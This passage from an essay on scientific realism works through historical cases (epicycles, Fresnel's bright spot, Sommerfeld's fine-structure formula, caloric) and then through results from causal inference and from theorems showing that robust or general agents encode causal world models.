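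Their main defence is the no-miracles argument, which *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) traces to the philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam. Smart argued in 1963 that the behaviour of cloud chambers and galvanometers is unsurprising if electrons exist, but would require countless lucky accidents if nothing like electrons existed. Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

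In terms of Bayes' rule, the argument is that a false theory has a very low probability of succeeding. But the chance that a successful theory is true also depends on how many false ones people propose. Suppose one in 200 proposed theories is roughly true, and all the true theories succeed, along with one in 50 of the false ones. Only about a fifth of the successful theories are then true. Realists can reply that one in 50 is far too high when the predictions are new and precise. The history of science gives some evidence on this, because it includes false theories that made such predictions.

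### Epicycles

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it stops, moves backwards for some weeks and then heads east again. In the second century, Ptolemy explained this by proposing that each planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle. His model gave useful predictions of where the planets would appear.

Circles on circles can produce almost any path. If we write positions in a plane as complex numbers, $re^{i\omega t}$ is a point going round a circle at a steady rate $\omega$, and a stack of circles gives

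$$z(t) = r_1e^{i\omega_1 t} + r_2e^{i\omega_2 t} + r_3e^{i\omega_3 t} + \dots$$

A sum of circular motions can match any unbroken path that a planet repeats as closely as one likes, even a square. A circle of radius 1 plus one of radius 1/9 that turns three times as fast the other way gives a square with rounded corners. Adding a circle of radius 1/25 that turns five times as fast in the original direction brings the path closer to a true square. Since epicycles could have fitted square orbits too, a good fit is not a severe test of the claim that planets move in circles.

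Ptolemy, however, used only one epicycle for most planets, and there is a reason why that worked. If the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, the position of Mars as seen from the Earth is

$$z(t) = R_{\text{Mars}}\,e^{i\omega_{\text{Mars}}t} - R_{\text{Earth}}\,e^{i\omega_{\text{Earth}}t},$$

which is a large circle plus a smaller one. Mars's epicycle is the Earth's own orbit in disguise. Ptolemy made its radius 0.658 of the large circle's, and the Earth's distance from the Sun is 0.656 of Mars's. He had captured a real relation and attached it to the wrong body.

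*The Problem of Underdetermination*, a set of lecture notes, suggests the early tie between Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's as a rare example of real theories that fit the evidence equally well. The tie concerned the planets' positions in the sky. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus went through a full set of phases, which couldn't happen if Venus always stayed between the Earth and the Sun, as in Ptolemy's system.

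### The bright spot behind a disc

In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a French Academy competition on diffraction, the spreading of light round the edges of objects. He treated light as waves in the ether, an invisible medium that supposedly filled all space. One of the judges, Siméon-Denis Poisson, preferred the particle theory. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc, which seemed absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. (Astronomers had seen it a century earlier, but apparently nobody involved knew.)

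To see why the spot appears, divide the wave that passes the disc into rings around it, each half a wavelength further from the centre of the shadow than the last. Light from neighbouring rings arrives out of step and partly cancels. If the rings contribute $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$, which shrink slowly, the total is

$$a_1 - a_2 + a_3 - a_4 + \dots \approx \tfrac{1}{2}a_1,$$

because each ring after the first is cancelled by half of each of its neighbours. A small disc blocks a few inner rings, so the sum starts with a slightly smaller $a_1$. The centre of the shadow is therefore almost as bright as it would be with no disc there.

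Physicists kept the calculation after they gave up the ether. It uses a wavelength, some distances and the rule that waves add. It doesn't depend on what the ether is made of, or on whether the ether vibrates along the ray or across it, a question Fresnel settled only later.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain the motion of Uranus. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within about one degree of the place Le Verrier had predicted.

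Le Verrier got many of the details about Neptune wrong. He was guided by a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets, and placed the new one at about 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with a period of 217 years. Neptune is at 30 times that distance and takes 165 years. His planet was about twice as heavy as Neptune, which partly made up for the extra distance. The direction he predicted for the planet was right during the relevant decades. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident.

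In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round, and it was moving 38 seconds of arc per century faster than the known planets could explain. He proposed one or more bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing one cross the Sun, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and two reported seeing it during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy, now put at 43 seconds, in 1915.

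Newton's theory is strictly false about both planets, with errors too small to matter at Uranus and just large enough to notice at Mercury. Le Verrier couldn't have learned from the success with Neptune where the theory would stop working, but in each case astronomers could look for the planet he had predicted.

### Sommerfeld's formula

Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained this by supposing that its electron can have only certain energies, numbered $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and emits light when it drops to a lower one. Some of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum are groups of closely spaced lines, known as the fine structure.

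Arnold Sommerfeld derived a formula for the fine structure in 1916. He pictured the electron moving round the nucleus in an ellipse, and allowed only ellipses for which certain measures of the motion were whole-number multiples of Planck's constant. Then he applied special relativity. The electron moves fastest near the nucleus, where its mass increases, so the ellipse itself slowly turns and the path becomes a rosette. As a result, orbits that had the same energy in Bohr's theory have slightly different energies:

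$$E = mc^2\left[1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{\left(N + \sqrt{K^2 - \alpha^2}\right)^2}\right]^{-1/2}.$$

Here $m$ is the electron's mass, $c$ is the speed of light and $\alpha$ is about 1/137. $N$ is the quantum number for motion towards and away from the nucleus, and $K$ is the quantum number for motion around it.

Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, reports that Friedrich Paschen told Sommerfeld his own measurements agreed with the theory "everywhere most beautifully". Einstein called the theory a revelation, and Max Planck compared it with Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune. However, the formula gives energies but not which drops between them occur. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, notes that physicists tried six versions of the theory, none of which matched the observed lines perfectly. Most leading physicists thought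 the successes far outweighed these problems.

In the quantum mechanics of the 1920s, electrons don't follow definite orbits. They also have spin, a built-in angular momentum that nobody knew about in 1916. Physicists now think spin is largely responsible for the fine structure. Yet when Charles Darwin (a grandson of the naturalist) and Walter Gordon solved Paul Dirac's new equation for hydrogen in 1928, they got exactly Sommerfeld's formula. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Sommerfeld's Miracle* quotes the physicist Ralph Kronig, who called this "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

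Erwin Schrödinger had earlier tried a relativistic wave equation without spin. All three theories lead to the formula above, but with different values of $N$ and $K$:

| Theory | $N$ | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld: orbits, no spin | 0, 1, 2, … | 1, 2, 3, … |
| Schrödinger: waves, no spin | ½, 1½, 2½, … | ½, 1½, 2½, … |
| Dirac: waves and spin | 0, 1, 2, … | 1, 2, 3, … |

The halves matter. With $n = N + K$, the formula is approximately

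$$E \approx mc^2 - \frac{mc^2\alpha^2}{2n^2}\left[1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{n^2}\left(\frac{n}{K} - \frac{3}{4}\right)\right].$$

When $n$ is 2, Sommerfeld's $K$ can be 1 or 2, so $n/K$ is 2 or 1, a difference of 1. Schrödinger's $K$ can be ½ or 1½, so $n/K$ is 4 or 4/3, a difference of 8/3. His equation therefore makes the splitting 8/3 times too large, as *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) also reports. His prediction was worse than Sommerfeld's even though he had replaced the false orbits with waves. According to *The Dirac equation* (2025), Dirac thought Schrödinger should have trusted his beautiful theory despite the data.

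If $l$ is the number that describes the electron's orbital angular momentum (0, 1, 2 and so on), the waves give $K = l + ½$. Spin adds or subtracts another half, which makes $K$ a whole number again, and $N$ shifts by a half the other way, so $n$ is unchanged. Keppeler's *Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations* derives both corrections within one approximate theory and finds that they are the same size. Many physicists conclude that Sommerfeld made two mistakes that happened to cancel. Schrödinger called the agreement fortuitous in a 1956 letter quoted in Suslov's *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (2024).

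Pizzochero gives a clearer example of cancelling errors. In metals, the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity, divided by the temperature, is nearly the same constant for all metals, about $2.4 \times 10^{-8}$ in standard units. In 1900 Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls, and his theory gives $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$. He had good reason to assume that the same electrons carry both heat and charge, which makes their number and the time between collisions cancel out of the ratio. The constant then depends on the electrons' heat capacity multiplied by the square of their speed. Drude came close to the right value only because his heat capacity was about 100 times too large and his squared speed about 100 times too small. Correcting only the speed makes the prediction dozens of times too large.

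### Laudan's historical argument

Larry Laudan used cases like these against realism in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). As Worrall describes the exchange, realists ask how today's theories could predict so well if nothing like electrons existed, and Laudan replies with a list of successful past theories that posited things we now think never existed. Those things include the ether, the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, and phlogiston, a substance that burning objects supposedly gave off.

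*The Problem of Underdetermination* gives the strictest form of the argument, which is that success cannot guarantee truth because successful past theories contradict successful present ones. Few realists claim a guarantee, so the inductive version matters more. It holds that today's successful theories will probably turn out false because so many earlier ones did. This inference depends on the sample of theories, and Laudan chose his examples instead of drawing them at random. Some had little success to explain, such as the theory that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids, which hardly predicted anything precise.

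Caloric theory is harder to dismiss because it helped correct the predicted speed of sound. Its supporters believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and that squeezing a gas forced hidden caloric into a form that raised the temperature. Newton's formula for the speed of sound, the square root of pressure divided by density, gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C, when the true speed is about 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who supported caloric theory, realised that a sound wave heats the air it compresses, which makes the air springier. His correction multiplies Newton's figure by about 1.18, which gives the right speed.

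Vickers has collected twenty cases in which a false theory predicted new facts, including Kekulé's theory of benzene and the pattern of planetary distances that misled Le Verrier. The essay *The Biggest Unsolved Problem in Philosophy of Science* lists them.

### Which parts deserve the credit

Most realists now reply that a false theory can succeed because of its true parts. In 1993, Philip Kitcher distinguished "working posits" from those that scientists merely presuppose, and in 1999 Stathis Psillos similarly separated the parts of a theory that contribute to a success from the idle ones. On this view, a success supports only the parts that contributed to it. Fresnel's success supports the claim that light adds like waves, but not his beliefs about the ether. Laplace's prediction required compression to heat the air too quickly for the heat to escape, but did not require heat to be a fluid.

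Bohr's theory also seems to fit this reply. He predicted the spectrum of ionised helium to five significant figures. John Norton has shown that one can replace Bohr's "orbits" with "states of definite energy" and still derive the main result. The derivation starts from a known formula for hydrogen's spectral lines, and much of what seemed to depend on the orbits comes from that formula.

Sommerfeld had no such formula for the fine structure. Someone trying to sort his assumptions in 1916 might have listed the electrical attraction between electron and nucleus, the restriction to certain energies, special relativity, the whole-number rule and the elliptical path. All but the elliptical path survive in some form. At the time, though, the path looked at least as essential as the others, because the whole-number rule applied to quantities that described motion along it.

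In 2012 Vickers thought that this case almost certainly defeated the realists' reply. He reasoned that if Sommerfeld's true assumptions had been enough, modern physicists could derive the fine structure from them without spin, and they can't. By 2018 he had changed his mind. Dirac hadn't assumed spin either, since it followed from making quantum mechanics relativistic. In Sommerfeld's theory, relativity makes the electron's elliptical orbit turn, and Vickers argues that this turning plays the same part in the balance of angular momentum as spin does in Dirac's. He relies on Lawrence Biedenharn, who showed in 1983 that the two derivations correspond closely at each step. On this account, Sommerfeld's prediction was correct because of the abstract structure that his theory shares with Dirac's.

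One part of this defence seems weak. Vickers argues that Sommerfeld's rule was more specific than necessary, because Sommerfeld could have stayed neutral between whole numbers and whole numbers plus a half. That is true for Bohr's energies, which depend only on $N + K$, because adding a half to both numbers still gives a whole-number sum. But the fine structure also depends on $K$ by itself, and there the halves give Schrödinger's wrong answer unless spin corrects for them. Vickers replies that spin can't be removed from Dirac's theory as a separate ingredient. This may well be right, but a physicist who stayed neutral in 1916 would still have lost the formula.

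Vickers accepts that nobody at the time could have separated the structure cleanly from the orbits. He says the success should have raised belief in both, but more so in the structure. The difference depends on how probable the success would have been without orbits, but in 1916 nobody knew another way to derive the formula. Kyle Stanford argues that if realists call a part "working" because later theories kept it, they are bound to find that the working parts were true, and they learn nothing about which parts of today's theories will last.

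John Worrall's structural realism gives a simpler rule, which is to trust the equations and not the things they supposedly describe. His main example is Fresnel's theory of reflection. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, the reflected wave's amplitude, as a share of the incoming wave's, has the size

$$\frac{\sin(i - r)}{\sin(i + r)},$$

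where $i$ and $r$ are the angles of the incoming and refracted rays. Fresnel thought the amplitude measured the movement of ether. In Maxwell's later theory it measures the strength of an electric field, but the equation is the same.

The rule fits epicycles and Sommerfeld's formula well, although the formula's survival doesn't explain how Sommerfeld reached it from a false picture. The rule fits Drude's theory less well. His equation for the final constant survives with a different numerical factor, but the equations for speed and heat capacity that he used to derive it do not. In his theory the heat capacity doesn't depend on temperature, whereas in the quantum theory it is proportional to temperature. Philosophers also dispute how much we can learn from an equation once we no longer say what its symbols stand for, which is the point of Newman's objection.

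*The Biggest Unsolved Problem in Philosophy of Science* argues that the survival of equations favours structural realism, because people who regard theories as mere tools have no reason to expect it. But they do have a reason, since a new theory must reproduce the old theory's correct predictions. Its equations for those observable results must therefore agree closely with the old ones, whatever else the two theories imply.

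### Believing only what could be observed

Van Fraassen doesn't have to sort true parts from false ones, because his position, constructive empiricism, requires only that theories be right about everything observable, or "empirically adequate". He explains the success of science by selection. Theories compete, and scientists abandon those that fail, so it isn't surprising that the survivors have good records. According to Pizzochero, Jarrett Leplin objected that this explains why scientists hold successful theories, but not what makes those theories succeed. Selection on past results also doesn't explain why a surviving theory goes on to predict a new kind of result, such as the bright spot.

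Van Fraassen can decline to explain this, since he doesn't think every regularity needs an explanation. A better objection is that his line between observable and unobservable is in the wrong place. Vulcan would have been observable, so someone who believed only what Newton's theory implied about observable things had as much reason as anyone to expect it. Hydrogen's energy levels are not observable in his sense, but they have survived every change of theory since Bohr. His caution doesn't help with the gearbox either, because gears are large enough to see, and anyone who believes the three-gear model is empirically adequate already believes in three gears.

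*The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, an online essay, goes further and proposes that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict experience, and that a world beyond experience is an unnecessary assumption. A commenter replied with a dialogue set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and can in principle contain creatures that reason. One creature claims that there is a complete list of the state of every cell. Another tells the first to recite the list and, when it can't, calls the idea nonsense. But the first creature can have excellent evidence about the list, including the rules that its entries obey, even if it knows hardly any of the entries. The essay's author answered that this is still an inference from inside the grid and might be mistaken. That possibility is a reason to be less certain of the claim, but it doesn't make the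 claim nonsense.

The proposal also needs a rule for whose experiences count, and when. If only actual experiences count, the claims that a box has three gears and that it has five are again equally true when nobody opens it. If the experiences people would have had on opening it also count, something has to determine what they would have seen, and the obvious candidate is the number of gears in the box.

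## Tests by intervention, changed conditions and new tasks

People can learn something about a gearbox without opening it by doing more than turning the crank in the usual way. *Gears vs Behavior* gives two examples: attaching a motor to turn the crank faster than any person can, and throwing a previously untouched switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears. In these cases, a predictor fitted to the old record is no guide to what the wheel will do, but someone who knows the gears and can see what the switch moves can work it out.

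### Two lamps

Suppose a control panel has two lamps, X and Y, and an observer notes once a minute whether each is on (1) or off (0). Each minute's result is independent of the others, with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Two lamps, X and Y, are each on half the time and agree 80 per cent of the time. In one model, X causes Y. A random device switches X on half the time, and Y copies X with probability 0.8, so both lamps are on with probability 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. A model with the roles reversed, in which X copies Y, gives the same probabilities for all four combinations of on and off. Every observation is therefore equally probable under both models, and even a million observations would not change the odds between them.

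Now someone wires X to a battery so that it stays on. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as $do(X=1)$, to distinguish it from merely seeing that X is on. If X causes Y, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.8.$$

If Y causes X, the battery only cuts X off from its usual cause, and Y is still on with a probability of 0.5. Twenty minutes with the battery attached would probably be enough to tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If Y were on for 16 of those minutes, the odds in favour of X causing Y would rise by a factor of about 47.

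A hidden timer could also drive both lamps. If each lamp copies the timer with a probability of about 0.887, the observer sees the same table. Wiring X on leaves Y on 50 per cent of the time, whether the timer drives both lamps or Y causes X, so that test can't distinguish the two models. Wiring Y on would distinguish them, because X would then be on 80 per cent of the time if Y causes X and 50 per cent if the timer drives both.

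Conditions can also change without a planned experiment. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people built or tested a model and those in which they use it. Suppose X causes Y, and a fault makes X light up 90 per cent of the time. Y still copies X with probability 0.8, so Y is now on 74 per cent of the time. Someone with the right model has to replace only one number, how often X is on. Someone whose model starts with how often Y is on has to replace three: the chance that Y is on rises from 0.5 to 0.74, the chance that X is on when Y is on rises from 0.8 to 0.97, and the chance that X is on when Y is off rises from 0.2 to 0.69. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) found that in two-variable cases the model with the right causal direction adapts much faster if the change affects the cause. Other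 researchers had already proposed using the speed of adaptation to find out which direction is right.

### What observation leaves open

Pearl sorts questions about a system into seeing, doing and imagining. For two lamps, X and Y, "How often is Y on when X is on?" is about seeing, and "How often would Y be on if someone wired X to stay on?" is about doing. "Both lamps were off at noon, but would Y have been on if X had been?" is about imagining.

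*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines these levels with structural causal models. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model with stated probabilities, and a rule for each observed variable that sets its value from the background variables and the other observed ones. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged.

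In one of their examples, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients always survive if they take a certain drug, and the others always die if they take it. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who didn't. Yet if doctors gave it to everybody, only 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40 per cent would. A model fitted to the records would predict survival well as long as doctors prescribed in the same way, but it would badly mislead an official who used it to argue for treating everyone.

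Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost any structural causal model, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, so whatever the true model is, another model makes the same predictions about every observation but a different prediction about some intervention.

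If the observed variables depend on one another, the rival model can use a single hidden cause that sets all of them, much as the timer does. If they don't, the rival can contain an influence that has no effect under ordinary conditions. Suppose that two fair coins are tossed out of sight for each patient in a ward. In the true model, the first coin decides whether the patient gets a treatment and the second decides whether the patient recovers. In the rival, patients get the treatment if the coins match, and they recover if the first coin lands heads. The rival also has a rule that the treatment cures anyone whose coins land tails and then heads. Without intervention, this rule never applies, because those patients don't get the treatment. Both models therefore predict that treatment and recovery are unrelated. But if a doctor treats everyone, the recovery rate stays at a half in the true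 model and rises to three-quarters in the rival.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem still allows people to learn about causes from observations, but only with added assumptions. For example, suppose A and B are independent but each is correlated with C. If we assume that no independence comes from influences that happen to cancel exactly, C can't be a cause of A, because if it were, A would be correlated with B. We can't reason this way about the two lamps, because the record contains only one correlation.

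Experiments have a similar limit when the question is what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that half of all patients recover and half die, whether or not they are treated. The treatment may do nothing, or it may reverse every patient's fate, curing those who would have died and killing those who would have recovered. Models of these two possibilities predict the same result for every trial that compares groups of patients. They differ on whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it, which can't be tested because the same patient can't be observed both with and without the treatment.

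### The Phillips curve

The best-known example of Robert Lucas's 1976 warning about statistical regularities in economics is the Phillips curve. A. W. Phillips had examined almost a century of data and found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Lucas rejected the inference that a government could keep unemployment low forever by keeping inflation high. He complained, in a passage Wentworth quotes, that this idea had gone "from obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy".

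Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already published models that explained why the policy would fail. Their models differed, but both traced the pattern to individual people's decisions and to what those people expected prices to do. A simplified version of the idea is

$$u = u^{*} - a\,(\pi - \pi^{e}),$$

where $u$ is unemployment, $u^{*}$ is its usual level, $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^{e}$ is the inflation people expected and $a$ is a positive number. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, with expected inflation in mind. If prices then rise faster than expected, firms earn more from what they sell while wages lag behind, so they hire more people.

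Suppose $u^{*}$ is 5 per cent and $a$ is 0.5, and inflation has varied around 2 per cent for so long that everyone expects 2 per cent. Unemployment will be 3 per cent in years when inflation reaches 6 per cent, and the record will show a reliable trade-off between the two. If the government now aims for 6 per cent inflation every year, unemployment will be 3 per cent only until people expect the higher inflation, and then it will return to 5 per cent. If people later expect 8 per cent inflation but it stays at 6 per cent, unemployment will rise to 6 per cent.

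In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high for several years, a combination known as stagflation. Wentworth presents this as the collapse of a statistical model with no gears in it. The episode wasn't a clean experiment, because sharp rises in oil prices also raised both. But Friedman and Phelps had identified in advance the change that would break the pattern, which nobody could have learned from the old correlation alone. If expected inflation hardly moved during the period the long record covered, that record was not a severe test of the claim that higher inflation lowers unemployment.

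In *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, Chen and Zhu (2026) raise a similar worry about AI video generators, because realistic clips don't show that a generator would get the effects of an action right.

### Doing well when conditions change

Even perfect success at regulating a system does not show that the regulator is a model of it. For example, a heater that is always off perfectly regulates a room that is always warm, but it doesn't model anything. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby titled their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem in that paper shows only that some best regulator gives a fixed response to each state of the system, and the response may be the same for every state.

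Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents, meaning people, animals or machines that choose actions for a payoff. An agent's "regret" is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of the best possible. The result applies to agents that keep regret low under a wide range of "local" interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value, shifting it by a set amount or swapping on and off. The agent must also keep regret low under mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a stated probability.

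The two lamps show how such an agent gives away what it knows. Suppose an agent wins £1 for correctly guessing whether Y is on, but sees neither lamp. A tester tells it that a machine will wire X on with probability $q$, and will otherwise wire Y off. Let $p$ be the probability, unknown to the tester, that Y is on when someone has wired X on. Y will then be on with probability $qp$, so "on" is the better guess once $qp$ exceeds one half. The tester raises $q$ gradually and notes where the agent switches from "off" to "on". At that point

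$$p = \frac{1}{2q}.$$

If the agent switches when $q$ is 0.625, then $p$ is 0.8, and the tester has learned how strongly X affects Y from the agent's guesses alone. If Y causes X instead, $p$ is 0.5 and "on" never becomes the better guess.

The test is less precise when the agent is imperfect. An agent with regret of at most $\delta$ may choose the worse of the two guesses when their chances of winning differ by at most $\delta$. The tester's estimate of the true value $p$ then lies between $p/(1+\delta)$ and $p/(1-\delta)$. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and $p$ is 0.8, the estimate lies between about 0.76 and 0.84.

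Richens and Everitt prove that one can do the same for almost any decision problem of this type, however many variables it has. The agent's choices under all mixtures of local interventions reveal which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that affect the payoff, including those the agent never observes. The error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that someone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to make choices with low regret.

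*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers the intuition that to control a payoff whatever happens, an agent must know how the payoff's immediate causes affect it, how their own causes affect them, and so on upstream. The agent does not need an accurate model of what lies downstream. For example, if Y causes X and the agent earns money only from guesses about Y, it needs to know that X has no effect on Y, but not how Y affects X.

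The proof assumes that each variable has a finite number of values and that the list of variables includes every common cause. The best choice must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions, and that its choice can't affect the variables that determine its payoff, just as a guess about a lamp doesn't affect the lamp. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their environment, such as a robot that moves things around a factory. "Almost any" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average.

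The result doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, because good choices under interventions already carry information about the effects of intervening. Together, the two results imply that an agent which has only watched the lamps can't reliably make the right guesses, however it learns, unless it has some other source of information about which lamp is the cause. Richens and Everitt note that learning to adapt therefore includes a hidden problem of discovering causes.

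A critic could object that the theorem assumes nearly as much as it proves, since an agent that responds well to every intervention already has causal knowledge in some form. The objection seems partly right, but the theorem also shows that responses aimed at a single payoff are enough to recover the relations among all the variables that affect that payoff.

In practice, it is hard to establish that any real agent meets the condition. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment, and must know how it affects their diseases and symptoms. But no doctor faces every local intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.

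A tester can try only a sample of the possible changes. If an agent copes with 300 randomly chosen changes without failing, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 others chosen in the same way. That confidence doesn't extend to kinds of change the tester left out, which may be the ones that would expose a wrong model.

### Reaching many goals

An agent may also have to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent does this well enough, its choices determine an approximate model of its environment. Here, a model gives the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state.

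They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities stay fixed, and the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

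Suppose a robot can pull a drawer, which opens with an unknown probability $p$, and can close it again. There is a red button and a blue one. A tester gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press red first, then pull the drawer 100 times and have it open at most $k$ times;
- press blue first, then pull the drawer 100 times and have it open more than $k$ times.

If $p$ is 0.7, a competent robot will press blue when $k$ is 50, because the drawer will almost certainly open more than 50 times. It will press red when $k$ is 90. The best choice changes at 70, so the tester can estimate $p$ from the first button the robot presses for each value of $k$, without watching it pull the drawer.

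For the general case, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When $p$ is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that meets the condition for very long goals must therefore have an accurate model encoded in its choices, even if it often fails. However, the agent may still be quite wrong about rare events. If $p$ is 0.001, the bound on the error for goals of 101 steps is nearly 0.005, almost five times the true value.

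Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, at least in small environments.

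Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that aims only at the next step can be perfect at all its goals even though an observer couldn't use its choices to narrow down any of the probabilities of what its actions will do. For example, a robot that has to open a drawer in one action needs to know that pulling works better than pushing, but not how often pulling works.

We also learn less about structure from an agent's competence at many goals than from its competence under changed conditions. Suppose the two lamps are part of the state, and an action resets both at once according to the table. An agent can plan perfectly with the table without knowing which lamp is the cause, because none of its actions sets one lamp separately. Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

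*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the assumptions. It allows agents that choose partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons. Its chance of success would be the average of the two buttons' chances, which is at least half of the better one, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals, which offer a choice between only two sequences, are enough for agents that don't choose at random. With these goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$.

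Cifuentes's result also covers agents that can't see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same, an extension he calls somewhat counterintuitive. The best strategy for the goals in his proof is to make an informed first choice and then move at random. This succeeds as often as any other strategy because there is no time limit, and the agent uses its knowledge only in the first choice. The tester also defines success by the true state, so the agent may achieve a goal without ever being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, it might not need to know the underlying world at all. He adds that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

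### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In the drawer example, a robot could contain only a list of 101 entries, one for each value of $k$ from 0 to 100, with "blue" for every value below 70 and "red" for the rest. A tester who knows some probability theory can work out from this list that the drawer opens about 70 per cent of the time. But the robot never calculates with that number, and nothing in it stands for the drawer.

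The list works because there are so few goals. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals, even of the simpler kind he uses, grows exponentially with their length, so no real agent could store a separate answer for each. An agent of limited size that handles them all has to use what they have in common, and one efficient way is to store the probabilities and calculate from them. This makes it plausible that a capable agent uses something like the model a tester would recover, but the proof doesn't establish it. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the agent and change its internal states, as they have done with trained networks.

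The procedure can also recover a false model. If someone wrongly believes that the drawer opens 30 per cent of the time and chooses sensibly on that basis, they will switch from blue to red at about 30, and a tester will recover 0.3. Richens and colleagues point out that the same mathematics recovers an agent's own model, true or false, assuming only that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs. A tester can therefore infer from coherent choices what an agent's model is, or would be if it had one, but only success in the real environment is evidence that the model is true.

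### Payoff and accurate perception

Donald Hoffman and Chetan Prakash have argued that natural selection need not favour accurate perception, because it favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce. In a 2021 paper, "Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception", they and their colleagues compared a perceiver that estimates the true state of the world with one that registers only expected payoffs. They found that the payoff-based perceiver very probably wins if payoffs are assigned to states of the world at random and there are many possible perceptions.

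Suppose a water hole holds from 1 to 8 units of water with equal probability, and that too little and too much are both bad for drinking. The payoffs for the eight amounts are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. An animal that sees only two colours has to choose between two such holes. If the colours mean "4 or less" and "5 or more", they are accurate but don't help it choose, because the average payoff is 2.5 for either colour. If they mean "3 to 6" and "anything else", the averages are 3.5 and 1.5. Choosing the better colour whenever it is available then raises the animal's average payoff to 3. But because these colours group 1 unit with 8, they don't show which hole holds more.

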